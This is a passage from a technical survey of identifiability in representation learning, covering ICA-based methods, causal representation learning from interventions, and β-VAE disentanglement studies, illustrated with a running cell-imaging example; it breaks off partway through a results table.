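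Nelson and colleagues first prove a result about statistical identifiability. They assume that training fixes a network's final output, as when an autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. They also assume that the decoder nearly preserves distances, meaning that a small step in the representation changes the output by between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times the length of the step. If two runs produce the same outputs, applying one decoder and then the inverse of the other maps one representation to the other, and this map also nearly preserves distances. Since a map that preserves distances exactly can only rotate, reflect or shift, the two representations agree up to such a map, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²).

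The bound on the error shrinks slowly as the decoder distorts distances less. The square root is 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so cutting the distortion tenfold cuts the bound only about threefold. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and confirmed that the representations agreed more closely when the decoders distorted distances less.

Linear ICA can resolve the remaining rotation, so they apply whitening and ICA to the representation after training. Different runs then agree up to the order and signs of the coordinates, with a small error if the original error was small. To show that these coordinates are the true factors, the theorem also requires independent, non-Gaussian factors, perfect reconstruction, and a true mixing function that nearly preserves distances. Under these conditions, the learned representation differs from the true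 factors by little more than a rotation, which ICA can undo. Horan and colleagues proposed combining distance-preserving learning with ICA in 2021, and the new theorems relax the requirement that distances be preserved exactly.

A white square moving across a black image meets the distance condition. A small step to the right turns a strip of black pixels white at the square's right edge and a strip of white pixels black at its left edge, and the strips are the same size wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, the same step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the mixing function preserves distances only roughly. The original cell example violates the condition more severely, because raising the drug's effect and the lamp's brightness together changes the measurements much less than raising one and lowering the other.

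Users can check statistical identifiability by training a model twice and comparing the results. They can also measure how much the learned decoder stretches distances around particular points, and common training techniques tend to reduce this stretching. But Nelson and colleagues name the difficulty of testing the distance condition as the main limitation of their work. Testing it is even harder for the true mixing function, which users cannot examine. It is therefore easier for users to show that their runs agree than that the runs are correct. Nelson and colleagues tested the method on rendered images and microscope pictures of cells, which gives indirect evidence about how well it works when nobody can verify the assumptions.

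### Factors that act in perpendicular directions

A function that preserves distances also preserves right angles. The 2026 theorem by Simon and colleagues keeps the condition on right angles but drops the one on distances, so the size of each factor's effect can vary from place to place. Formally, the columns of the *Jacobian*, the matrix of the observation's rates of change with respect to each factor, are perpendicular everywhere. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues introduced this condition in 2021, but until 2026 the proofs that it identifies the factors covered only independent factors and special families of mixing functions.

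One version of the 2026 result allows factors to be dependent, as long as every combination of their values can occur. For example, high doses may usually occur with weak lamps, provided that each dose sometimes occurs with each lamp setting.

Simon and colleagues use a ball on a rectangular field to show why the combinations matter. One can describe the ball's position by its distances along the two sides of the field, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the condition on angles, but only the side distances can occur in every combination. Distance and direction cannot, because the ball can reach the greatest distances from the centre only in the directions of the corners.

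The proof generalises this example. If every combination of factor values occurs, the possible values fill a box once each factor is suitably rescaled. Any alternative set of factors must also fill a box, and the map between the boxes must send corners to corners and edges to edges. Given this and the right angles, the map can only reorder the factors or reverse their directions at a corner. To extend this result to the interior, the theorem assumes that the functions are very smooth. It also assumes that any interaction between factors is visible when they change one at a time.

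Users who choose the doses and lamp settings can ensure that every combination occurs. Simon and colleagues write, however, that the condition on angles is a criterion for what counts as a meaningful factor, not something to verify in a data set. This makes the theorem hard to refute and limits its use. The effects of the drug and the lamp on darkness and shrinkage are not perpendicular, so by this criterion the drug and the lamp do not count as the factors of the cell data, although a scientist would still want to recover them.

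### Factors that affect different measurements

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) relies on *which* measurements each factor affects. The method is for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of one observation, such as the next frame of a video, from that of a related one. JEPAs don't reconstruct the observation, so they have no decoder to restrict.

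The starting point is a theorem that Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved earlier in 2026 about LeJEPA, a version that pushes its representations towards a Gaussian distribution. They assume that the true factors are independent and Gaussian, and that each moves from one moment to the next according to

z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every factor. Under these assumptions, the best possible representation is a rotation or reflection of the true factors. Linear ICA cannot find the right rotation, because the factors are Gaussian.

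Zheng and colleagues distinguish the true factors from rotated ones using each factor's *footprint*, the set of measurements it affects. In the original cell example, the drug affects darkness and shrinkage, while the lamp affects only darkness, for a total of three effects. After the 45-degree rotation, *a* and *b* both affect both measurements, for a total of four. DSReg chooses the rotation with the fewest effects. Its theorem guarantees the true factors, up to order and sign, if no two of them have the same footprint and no fixed combination of factor changes cancels out in a measurement that those factors affect.

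The simple formulas used so far violate the condition about cancelling. Darkness is 2*d* − *l*, so raising *l* by twice as much as *d* leaves darkness unchanged. The scientists could therefore choose a rotation in which one coordinate has no effect on darkness and the other affects both measurements. This rotation and the true solution both have three effects, so DSReg could not tell them apart. Nonlinear mixing, which causes the problem in the impossibility theorems, helps here. If the lamp's effect on darkness levels off as the lamp gets brighter, no single ratio cancels everywhere, and only the true factors give three effects.

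The footprint condition is weaker than those of earlier sparsity theorems, several of which did not allow one factor's footprint to contain another's. Those theorems therefore excluded lighting, which can affect every pixel and so contain every other factor's footprint. DSReg can handle lighting as long as no other factor also affects everything. It cannot separate the drug from the lamp when the lamp warms the cells, because both then affect darkness and shrinkage.

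In practice, DSReg estimates the effects by fitting small linear regressions of the measurements on the representation around many points in the data. It then looks for the rotation that minimises the sum of the effects' absolute sizes, which is easier to optimise than the number of effects. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria can in principle select different rotations, and in the tests that compared them, an exact count did at least as well as the sum. All of their tests used simulated or rendered data.

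Users can partly check the footprints. If two true factors share a footprint and the other assumptions hold, the two coordinates that DSReg returns in their place will also share one, which is a sign that they may be mixed. The Gaussian assumption is harder to check because LeJEPA's training makes the representation look Gaussian whether or not the factors are. The assumption of equal persistence is doubtful for the cells, since the drug acts over hours and the lamp may stay the same for months. DSReg works on any representation that is a linear transformation of the true factors, so it does not have to rely on LeJEPA's assumptions. Without them, though, users need another reason to believe that their representation has this form.

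## What causal models and interventions add

Most of the results so far assume that the factors are independent, at least within each environment. This fails whenever one factor influences another. Suppose the technician in laboratory A turns up the lamp for cells that look dark. The lamp's brightness then follows the drug's effect, apart from the technician's inconsistencies:

*l* = *d* + *u*.

Here *u* is how much brighter the lamp is than the technician's usual setting for such a cell, and it is independent of *d*. A method that looks for independent coordinates cannot return *d* and *l*, because they are dependent. If the mixing is linear and at most one of *d* and *u* is Gaussian, linear ICA returns *d* and *u* instead.

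The pair (*d*, *u*) loses no information, and repeated training runs would produce the same pair. But *u* is a poor substitute for the lamp's brightness. It is zero for an average cell under an average lamp, and also for a strongly affected cell under a very bright lamp if the technician made the usual adjustment, so it can't be used to tell these two lamps apart. Researchers who want *l* itself need a criterion other than independence, and they have taken one from the theory of causation.

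### Structural causal models and interventions

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the programme. A *structural causal model* gives each variable an assignment of the form

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ are the variable's direct causes, or parents, and Uᵢ is noise that is independent of the noise in the other assignments. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a graph, which must not contain loops. In the cell example, *d* has no parents and *l* := *d* + *u*, so the graph is *d* → *l*. The sign := matters because an assignment works in only one direction. Algebra allows us to write *d* = *l* − *u*, but turning up the lamp does not make the drug stronger.

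An *intervention* replaces one assignment and leaves the others as they were. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) use interventions to define causation. One variable has a causal effect on another if setting the first to different values changes the distribution of the second. To distinguish this from correlation, they give the example of two genes whose activity is equally strongly correlated with a trait. The correlations alone can't predict what switching off each gene will do. Switching off gene A reduces the trait because A is a cause of it, but switching off gene B doesn't affect the trait because the two only share a cause.

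A *perfect* intervention removes the influence of a variable's causes, for example when a computer sets the lamp at random and ignores the cell. An *imperfect* or *soft* intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes but may keep some of their influence, as when a new technician adjusts the lamp half as much. Schölkopf and colleagues reserve "perfect" for fixing a variable at a constant, but most of the later theorems also allow a random new value.

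A perfect intervention on the lamp distinguishes *l* from *u*. Once the computer sets the lamp, *l* no longer depends on *d*, so the intervention has removed an arrow. But *l* − *d*, which used to be independent of *d*, now depends on it. If (*d*, *u*) were the causal variables, the intervention would have added an arrow, which perfect interventions do not do. If the technician merely became more erratic, the change would not distinguish *l* from *u*, because a wider spread in *u* fits both descriptions.

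*Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover both the variables and the arrows between them from raw data such as pictures. Its main working assumption, the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, is that the rule producing each variable from its causes neither influences the other rules nor carries information about them. The rules can be independent even when the variables are strongly dependent, as *d* and *l* are.

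Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model made up of a distribution of altitudes and a rule for predicting temperature from altitude can therefore keep the rule when it is applied to the other country. Both parts would have to change in a model made up of a distribution of temperatures and a rule for inferring altitude from temperature.

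They generalise this into the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. Suppose *d* and *u* both have a variance of 1 in laboratory A. Laboratory B tests a wider range of doses, so *d* has a variance of 4, but its technicians adjust the lamp in the same way. In the causal direction, only the distribution of *d* changes. In the reverse direction, the variance of *l* rises from 2 to 5, and the best estimate of *d* from the lamp changes from 0.5*l* to 0.8*l*. The hypothesis does not cover every case, because a laboratory with different doses, staff and cameras could change every mechanism at once.

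### How interventions identify two factors

Causal variables are harder to recover from pictures than from direct measurements, since the mixing function is unknown too. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, proved that three data sets are enough when there are two factors. The causal rules and the mixing function can take almost any form, as long as they are smooth and different factor values give different pictures. In the cell example, with *d* and *u* Gaussian, the three data sets could be

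- normal data, in which the technician adjusts the lamp as usual;
- dose data, in which higher doses raise the mean of *d* from 0 to 1 and the technician carries on as usual;
- lamp data, in which a computer draws *l* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The input to the learning method identifies the normal data set, but not which factor changed in either of the others. Let (z₁, z₂) be the coordinates of any causal model that reproduces all three data sets and explains the dose and lamp data by perfect interventions on different coordinates. Both (*d*, *l*) and (z₁, z₂) describe each picture completely, so a smooth one-to-one map connects them. The proof shows that each of z₁ and z₂ depends on only one of the factors *d* and *l*.

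Start by comparing how probable a picture is in the dose data and in the normal data. The contribution of the mixing function cancels, as it did in the proof for identifiable VAEs, and so does the technician's rule, which is the same in both data sets. This leaves

ln p(**x** | dose) − ln p(**x** | normal) = *d* − 0.5.

If the learned model attributes the change in dose to z₁, the same reasoning shows that this difference depends only on z₁. Because the difference rises steadily with *d*, its value determines *d*, so *d* also depends only on z₁.

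In the lamp data, *l* is independent of *d*, and the learned model makes z₂ independent of z₁. Fixing z₁ also fixes *d*, so z₂ and *l* each have the same distribution at every value of z₁. A smooth one-to-one map from z₂ to *l* must then match their percentiles, in the same order or in reverse. So *l* is the same function of z₂ whatever the value of z₁, and the two factors are separated. If the technician had still taken some account of the cell, the distribution of *l* would have varied with *d*, and this argument would have failed.

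In the normal data, *d* and *l* are dependent, so z₁ and z₂ are too, and the learned model needs an arrow between them.

It remains possible that the model has the interventions the wrong way round and attributes the change in dose to z₂ and the change in the lamp to z₁. The comparison of lamp data with normal data gives

ln p(**x** | lamp) − ln p(**x** | normal) = 0.5*d*² − *dl*,

which would then depend only on z₁. But a model that blames z₂ for the change in dose implies that z₁ has the same distribution in the dose data as in the normal data, so this quantity would have the same average in both. Its average is actually −0.5 in the normal data and −1 in the dose data, which rules the model out. For the general theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues have to assume that no coincidence makes such quantities match. They argue that a match would require the interventions to be finely tuned to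 the original mechanisms.

The theorem also requires that the lamp comparison never level off as *l* changes, but in this example it levels off for cells with *d* = 0. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the example, but a result for linear Gaussian models, described below, does.

The method may still return the factors in a different order, if the arrows allow it, and may stretch each one by any smooth one-to-one function. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that more interventions could not remove this ambiguity, because every intervention on the true factors has an equivalent on the stretched ones that produces the same pictures. The scientists would therefore learn that one coordinate influences the other but not the units of either, so they could not predict the exact outcome of a new lamp setting. They could still measure how strongly *d* influences *l*, using an information-based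 quantity that stretching does not change.

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-factor theorem on 50 simulated processes. They fitted one model with the right arrow and intervention targets and others with the wrong ones. The right model usually fitted new data best, and it was the only one to recover the factors approximately. Repeating this search with many factors is impractical because the number of possible graphs and targets grows too quickly.

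### More factors and weaker interventions

With more than two factors, there are many more ways to misattribute the interventions; ten factors allow 3,628,799 wrong assignments. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring two different perfect interventions on each factor and assuming it is known which data sets form a pair. They conjecture that one intervention per factor would be enough. Their method does not require the target of each pair to be known, but this weakens the assumptions less than it seems to. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved that, for interventions on single factors, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to relabelling the factors.

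Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, need only one perfect intervention per factor, with unknown targets, plus a normal data set. In return, they assume that each factor is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The mixing function can still be almost any smooth one-to-one function. Under these assumptions, comparing an intervention with the normal data always gives a sum of a few squares. The lamp comparison, for example, equals

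0.5(*l* − *d*)² − 0.5*l*².

One square contains *l* − *d*, the noise in the technician's old rule, and the other contains *l*, which the computer now sets directly. An intervention on one factor produces at most two such squares, or at most one if the factor has no causes. Buchholz and colleagues use this pattern to work through the graph from causes to effects. They first show that any two models that fit the data differ only by a linear transformation. They then use an earlier theorem by Squires and colleagues, for linear mixing, to separate the factors up to order and scale.

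Buchholz and colleagues also constructed counterexamples showing which assumptions they could not drop. If every intervention changes only a factor's noise, the data are compatible with any graph. If the interventions are soft but do change how the factors depend on their causes, the data determine only which factors are upstream of which others. Fixing factors at constants, the simplest kind of perfect intervention, is also not enough when the mixing is nonlinear.

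A theorem of this kind guarantees that only the right answer fits perfectly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish intervention data from normal data. In simulations with ten factors, 100 measurements and nonlinear mixing, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, against 0.62 for an ordinary VAE. These interventions shifted the factors' means. In a test on linear mixtures, the interventions cut each factor off from its causes and changed its variance, but did not shift its mean. The same kind of network scored 0.05, even though the theorem still applied. Buchholz and colleagues explain that training often gets stuck in a poor solution when the means do not shift.

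Ng and colleagues instead allow soft interventions on several factors at once, with unknown targets, and almost any smooth one-to-one mixing function. They assume that each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, or a related form in which the amount of noise varies. This assumption helps reveal the direction of the causal arrows. If *l* equals some function of *d* plus Gaussian noise, the log-probability is always quadratic in *l*, but it is generally not quadratic in *d* when the function is curved. The method can use this difference to identify a factor that causes no other factor, set it aside and repeat the process.

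Their theorem guarantees recovery of the whole graph, but not always of each factor by itself. A learned coordinate may mix a factor with any of its causes that also directly influence all of the factor's effects. In this example the lamp has no effects, so all its causes qualify, and the method might return *l* − 0.5*d* instead of *l*. Soft interventions can't distinguish the two, because *l* − 0.5*d* is also some function of *d* plus noise in every environment. The theorem also requires many environments, whose distributions must differ in sufficiently varied ways. By its formulas, even two factors joined by one arrow require eight environments.

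### Fewer environments and finite samples

These theorems assume that the scientists know the exact distribution of pictures in each environment, which would take infinite data. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) works out how large the errors can be with a finite sample. It also requires fewer environments. If every intervention targets a single factor, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of factors. Lee and colleagues intervene on several factors at once, so the number of environments they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

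The scientists' interventions freeze factors at a constant value. With six factors and four environments, they can freeze each factor in a different pair of environments. Four environments form six pairs, so each environment has three frozen factors and three that vary. With ten environments, they could freeze up to 252 factors, each in a different set of five. They do not need to know which factors they froze in which environments, but for any two factors, each must be frozen in some environment where the other varies.

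The mixing has to be linear and free of noise, so each factor pushes the measurements along one fixed direction. In the example with six factors, the measurements in each environment vary only within a three-dimensional space spanned by the directions of the unfrozen factors. The method recovers the model in three steps:

1. It computes how many dimensions these spaces share in every combination of environments. The counts reveal which factors are frozen where.
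2. For each factor, it takes the environments in which that factor varies and finds what their spaces have in common. With six factors, each one varies in two environments, and the two spaces share exactly one direction, which belongs to that factor. Once the method has all the directions, it can compute the factors from the measurements.
3. It looks for weighted sums of the factors that contain only one factor's own noise, as *l* − *d* contains only *u*. To find them, it compares two batches of normal data in which the variance of each factor's noise has changed by a different proportion. The weights show which factors influence which.

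The bound on the error in the estimated directions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. The only earlier bounds that Lee and colleagues know of, from Acartürk and colleagues in 2024, shrink with the fourth root of n, so halving them takes sixteen times as much data. The method also recovers all the arrows with high probability, as long as no causal influence is too weak for the sample size.

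Biologists can disable several genes at once with the editing tool CRISPR, so interventions on many targets are realistic. The assumption of linear mixing without noise is much less realistic, since it excludes ordinary pictures.

The table compares the main results. The environment counts are for ten factors unless otherwise noted, and they include the normal environment where a theorem requires it.

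| Result | Causal rules | Mixing function | Interventions | Environments | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | Almost any | Smooth, one-to-one | One perfect per factor, targets unknown | 3 (for two factors) | Order, and a stretching of each factor |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Almost any | Smooth, one-to-one | Two perfect per factor, pairs known | 20 | Order, and a stretching of each factor |
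| Buchholz and colleagues, perfect | Linear, Gaussian | Smooth, one-to-one | One per factor, targets unknown | 11 | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues, soft | Linear, Gaussian | Smooth, one-to-one | One per factor, targets unknown, more than a change of noise | 11 | Everything except which factors lie upstream of which |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Smooth, one-to-one | Soft, several factors at once, targets unknown | 21 or more | Order, and mixing with some of a factor's causes |
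| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear, no noise | Several factors frozen at once, targets unknown | 6, with two noise levels | Order and scale |

### What the proofs have in common

Every proof above compares data sets and uses something that stays the same between them. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, based a general theorem on this and derived 30 existing results from it. The shared property depends on the method. Two photographs of one cell share the actual value of the drug's effect, while the normal data and the lamp data share only the distribution of that effect. In a film, the rule for how a factor changes from one frame to the next may stay the same.

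The theorem requires that the representation keep all the information about the unchanging factors, that the chosen coordinates satisfy the known invariance, and that the invariance fail if a coordinate depends on any other factor. Under these conditions, the method recovers the unchanging factors as a block, separate from the rest but possibly mixed with one another. Several invariances that single out different factors can separate them completely. Factors that no invariance covers generally remain unidentified unless they are independent of the recovered ones.

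Yao and colleagues argue that the invariance need not come from a real intervention, and they tested this by simulating a change that no physical intervention could produce. They simulated three factors in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, and replaced the distribution of z₂ while z₃ still depended on the *old* value of z₂. This left the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged, and a standard interventional method still recovered those two as a block. The recovered coordinates explained about 86% of the variation in z₁, 87% in z₃ and 7% in z₂. The simulation is small, but it supports their distinction between finding the variables, which requires only a suitable invariance, and finding the causal arrows between them, which usually requires causal assumptions such as interventions.

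Yao and colleagues also applied the idea to videos of ants, to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. Cadei and colleagues, who collected the videos, had found that existing methods for multiple views or interventions did not fit the data. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise grooming and penalised it for performing better on some videos than on others. In one set of tests, the best penalty reduced the bias in the estimated effect from about 100% of the true effect to 20%. Stronger penalties eventually made the results worse. The experiment shows that a known invariance can improve an estimate, but it did not test whether the classifier had separated the factors.

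Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, look at what changes between conditions instead. In their models, a condition such as a laboratory or a treatment selects the settings of a "modulator", which determines the distribution of the factors, and the factors produce the observation. Their central quantity is the *attribute potential*,

ln p(**c** | a) − ln p(**c** | a₀),

where **c** holds the factors, a is a condition and a₀ is a reference condition. The expressions *d* − 0.5 and 0.5*d*² − *dl* from the proof above are attribute potentials. Two models that produce the same observations must have matching potentials once we translate the factors of one into those of the other. Identifiability therefore depends on which translations preserve every observed potential. The framework does not replace the individual proofs, which still have to show that only harmless translations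 do so.

The framework adds an exact criterion for predicting conditions that nobody has observed. Two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on a new one exactly when the match between their potentials extends to it. Suppose the scientists want to predict the pictures they would get if they raised the doses *and* let the computer set the lamp. The potential for this combination is the sum of the two they already have. Any two models that fit the three data sets and treat the new condition as both interventions at once will therefore predict the same pictures, even if one of them mixes the factors. The existing potentials do not determine the potential for a much higher dose than any the scientists have tried, unless they assume how the potential depends on the dose.

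### When suitable interventions are not available

Scientists rarely have the interventions this approach requires. Setting a lamp is easy, but Ng and colleagues point out that many biological tools, including RNA interference, change how a gene behaves without cutting it off from its causes. Scientists also can't easily confirm that an intervention affected only one factor when they don't yet know what the factors are. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports that even on an optical bench with known controls, the methods tested did not consistently recover the factors.

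Newer theorems partly address the objection by requiring less of the interventions, but each requires more in other respects. Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions on several unknown targets, but they need more environments and leave some factors mixed with their causes. Lee and colleagues need few environments but assume linear mixing. All the theorems in the table also require the mixing function to be the same in every environment, so their guarantees might not hold if one laboratory used a different camera.

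Another reply is that environments often differ without anyone intervening. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, treat deliberate interventions and passive changes in the same mathematical framework. For two *observed* variables, they proved that the direction of causation is identifiable if either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism that produces the effect varies across environments while the other stays fixed. For example, in the two laboratories with different dose ranges, the lamp follows the drug's effect by the same rule, but the best estimate of the drug's effect from the lamp changes from 0.5*l* to 0.8*l*. This asymmetry suggests that the drug influences the lamp and not the reverse.

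This example takes the values of *d* and *l* as given, but a system that starts from pictures has to find them first. Natural variation may then have to meet a more demanding condition. Reizinger and colleagues discuss a method by Liu and colleagues that recovers hidden causal variables from changing environments. For each variable, the method requires an environment in which the variable's causes no longer influence it, which Reizinger and colleagues compare to emulating a perfect intervention. A third laboratory whose technicians never adjust the lamp would provide such an environment for *l* without anyone planning it.

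Identifying a causal model, even from perfect interventions, does not guarantee that it correctly describes the effects of actions in the laboratory. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a two-variable example in which two environments correspond to perfect interventions on single variables, so an existing theorem identifies a causal model up to the order and scale of its variables. Yet under two definitions that the paper considers, the model is not valid for those same interventions. Guaranteeing a correct description requires further assumptions about which laboratory actions count as which interventions in the model.

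## Experiments on images whose factors are known

The theorems describe what a method would recover with unlimited data and perfect training. To test what a method recovers in practice, researchers need data whose factors they already know, and the easiest way to get it is to generate the images themselves.

### Pictures made from a list of factors

The most widely used set is dSprites, which consists of small black-and-white pictures, each showing one white shape. A program drew one picture for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, for a total of 737,280 pictures (*Is Disentanglement all you need?*, 2021). Shapes3D contains 480,000 colour pictures of an object in a room. Its factors are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's shape, size and orientation.

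MPI3D is a dataset of images of a robotic arm moving an object. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) lists its seven factors: six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions along each of two axes, which combine to give 1,036,800 images. One version of MPI3D contains photographs of a real arm, and the others contain computer renderings of the same scene.

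Researchers know the factor values behind every picture, so they can test a representation by holding one factor fixed. For the *FactorVAE score*, they encode 64 pictures that share one factor, such as object size, but differ at random in everything else. They then find the coordinate that varies least compared with how much it usually varies. If the representation is disentangled, that should be the coordinate for size. A simple classifier uses this coordinate to guess which factor the researchers fixed, and its accuracy is the score.

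The entangled list (*d* + *l*, *d* − *l*) from the cell example does badly on this test. When either *d* or *l* stays fixed, both coordinates vary equally, so the classifier can only guess. Other scores measure different properties and do not always agree with this one.

### How β-VAE and its relatives work

Most methods tested on these pictures are modified VAEs. For each picture **x**, a VAE's encoder produces a normal distribution for every coordinate, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, instead of a single number. The decoder receives a random sample **z** from these distributions and assigns a probability p(**x**|**z**) to the picture.

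Training should make the observed pictures as probable as possible. The probability of a picture is the average of p(**x**|**z**) over the *prior* p(**z**), which is usually a set of independent standard bell curves. This average is too expensive to compute directly, because most draws from the prior have nothing to do with the picture. The encoder's distribution q(**z**|**x**) concentrates on the relevant draws, and we can rewrite the average in terms of it:

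p(**x**) = E_q[p(**x**|**z**) p(**z**) / q(**z**|**x**)].

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

ln p(**x**) ≥ E_q[ln p(**x**|**z**)] − KL(q(**z**|**x**) ‖ p(**z**)).

A VAE maximises the right-hand side. Its first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's curves are from the prior. For each coordinate it equals

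½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

This is zero if the encoder returns μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 for every picture, so that the coordinate carries no information. For a coordinate with μᵢ = 1 and σᵢ = 0.5, it is 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The second term therefore penalizes the encoder for putting information in the coordinates.

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies this charge by a number β:

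E_q[ln p(**x**|**z**)] − β KL(q(**z**|**x**) ‖ p(**z**)).

With β = 1, a β-VAE is an ordinary VAE. A larger β increases the penalty on encoded information, so the encoder keeps only information that improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The reconstructed images therefore tend to be less accurate.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the encoder's noise explains why penalizing information leads to separate factors. Suppose the drug's effect *d* changes the cell pictures more than the lamp's brightness *l* does. An encoder that can pass on only a little information should then record *d* precisely and *l* roughly. With the coordinates (*d*, *l*), it can do so by choosing a small σ for *d* and a large σ for *l*. It can't do so with the rotated coordinates *a* and *b*, because it adds noise to each coordinate independently.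 Calculating either *d* or *l* from *a* and *b* mixes the two noises in equal parts, so both factors come out equally precise whatever σs the encoder chooses.

β-VAE therefore has a reason to prefer the unmixed pair, and this is the kind of inductive bias that the impossibility theorem leaves room for. But the reason disappears if two factors deserve equal precision, as the horizontal and vertical positions in dSprites do.

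Burgess and colleagues tested part of this account by giving a decoder the true dSprites factors, with adjustable noise on each, and slowly raising the total information from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model used all of the information for position, split equally between horizontal and vertical. Size followed at about 6 nats, then shape, and finally rotation. The factors therefore differ in how much they improve the reconstruction, as the account requires. Because the researchers supplied the factors, the experiment does not show that an encoder would find them. It led to a method called AnnealedVAE, which raises the limit on information during training in the hope that the encoder will learn one factor at a time.

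Other variants start from a closer look at the charge. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* sets out, its average over all pictures has two parts:

I(**x**; **z**) + KL(q(**z**) ‖ p(**z**)).

The first part is the information that the representation holds about the picture. The second measures how much q(**z**), the distribution of representations over the whole data set, differs from the prior. A large β penalises both, but only the second penalty encourages independent coordinates.

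*FactorVAE* and *β-TCVAE* leave the original charge as it is and add a penalty on the *total correlation*,

KL(q(**z**) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(zₙ)),

which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. They differ in how they estimate it. FactorVAE trains a second network to tell genuine representations from ones whose coordinates come from different pictures, while β-TCVAE uses a formula that it can apply to each batch of training data. *DIP-VAE* takes a simpler route and penalises covariances between coordinates, as well as variances that differ from 1. Its first version applies the penalty to the encoder's means and its second to the random draws.

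None of these extra penalties can distinguish (*d*, *l*) from the rotated pair (*a*, *b*) when both factors are Gaussian. If a method separates the two factors anyway, some other feature of the network, such as the independent noise, must be responsible.

### The 12,000-model study

By 2018 researchers had published many encouraging results with these methods, often with different networks, settings and scores. Locatello and colleagues therefore accompanied their impossibility theorem with a large comparison of six methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE) on seven data sets. They tried six penalty strengths for each method and trained every combination of method, data set and strength from 50 random starting points, or *seeds*, for more than 12,000 models in total. All the models used the same network architecture and ten coordinates. The data included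 dSprites, Shapes3D, pictures of cars and toys, and three harder versions of dSprites, one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as its background.

No method was consistently the best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and a bad seed.

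Lucky runs are also hard to identify without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relationship between the disentanglement scores and quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error. They also tried choosing the setting on one data set, where labels were available, and reusing it on another. A model with the transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59% of trials, not much better than chance. The figure fell to 55% when the score changed as well as the data set. Even with the same data set and score, it was only 81%, because results with a good setting still depend on the random seed.

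Most of the penalties apply to the encoder's random draws, but users normally take the means as the representation. The study also found that stronger penalties generally made the draws less correlated but often made the means more correlated. The main exception was the first version of DIP-VAE, which penalises the means directly.

Locatello and colleagues tested the common claim that disentangled representations let later systems learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, and compared their accuracy after 100 examples and after 10,000. Classifiers did not reliably learn from fewer examples when the representation had a higher disentanglement score. They cautioned that few of their models were well disentangled, so models that were better disentangled might have produced a different result.

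The longer version of the study added the MPI3D dataset and brought the total to more than 14,000 models. The main conclusions did not change, and they are still about methods from 2017 and 2018 trained on individual, unlabelled images.

### A plain autoencoder with ICA

Nelson and colleagues, whose 2026 theorem covers mixing functions that nearly preserve distances, tested a much simpler method. They trained an ordinary autoencoder with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and so limits how much the decoder can stretch distances. They then applied linear ICA to the representation. The comparison used Shapes3D, the photographs in MPI3D, and two sets of rendered rooms, Falcor3D and Isaac3D.

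They reported three scores. *Modularity* is high if each coordinate carries only one factor, *explicitness* if the factors are easy to predict from the whole representation, and *compactness* if each factor occupies only one coordinate. The first three columns of numbers are averages over the four data sets.

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness | Modularity, Shapes3D | Modularity, MPI3D |
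|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
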